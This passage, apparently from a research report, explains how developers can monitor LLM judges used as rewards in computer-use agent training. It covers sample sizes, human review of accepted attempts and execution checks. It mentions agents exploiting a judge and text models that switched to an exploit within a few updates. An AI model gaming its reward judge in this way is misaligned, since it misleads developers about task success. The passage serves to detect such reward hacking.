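| 10% of attempts | 71 |
| 15% | 110 |
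| 20% | 149 |
| 30% | 227 |

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, judges disagreed with people on 7% to 26% of attempts, so about 150 attempts is a reasonable starting sample for checking a judge against people. The attempts should come from different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to share the same error. A developer therefore learns less from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight tasks.

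A gap alone may not mean that the agent is exploiting the judge, because a strict or lenient judge produces one from the start. The warning sign is a change in the gap. Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a single gap, because both the earlier and later measurements are uncertain. With 20% disagreement, detecting a ten-point rise takes about 300 attempts at each check.

Reviewing only the attempts that the judge accepted takes less work. Suppose the judge accepts half of all attempts, and wrong acceptances rise from 5% to 15% of all attempts. The share of acceptances that are wrong would then rise from 10% to 30%, and reviewing about 60 acceptances at each check would be enough to detect the increase. Xue and colleagues reviewed about 50 per round. This method misses wrong rejections, but those do less harm.

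Carefully reviewing 60 accepted attempts can reveal an exploit before it has much effect on the averages. If an exploit appears in 5% of accepted attempts, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it at least once, and a reviewer who recognises it doesn't have to wait for a statistically clear gap.

But human reviewers miss failures too. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. If reviewers overlook a third of the wrong acceptances, a ten-point gap shrinks to less than seven points in their data, and detecting it takes more than twice as many attempts. Reviewers may need to see the final files and settings as well as the screenshots.

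Execution checks are more consistent and can be reused at every stage of training. At OSWorld's rate of two hours per task, checks for 150 tasks would take about 300 hours to write. That is a lot of work, but it only has to be done once, and it is far less than writing a check for every task in a training set of thousands.

Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. With ten separate checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Keeping that overall chance near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which increases the sample needed for each check from about 150 attempts to 250. Infrequent checks are risky too, because some of the text models in earlier experiments went from normal answers to an exploit within a few updates.

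Wan and colleagues showed that this monitoring can detect a drifting judge in computer-use training. They did not stop a run or repair a judge in response, so their results don't show how much task success acting on an early warning would preserve. A developer who does repair the judge should keep a second set of tasks in reserve, because if the judge is adjusted repeatedly until the gap on one set disappears, it may only have been fitted to those tasks.
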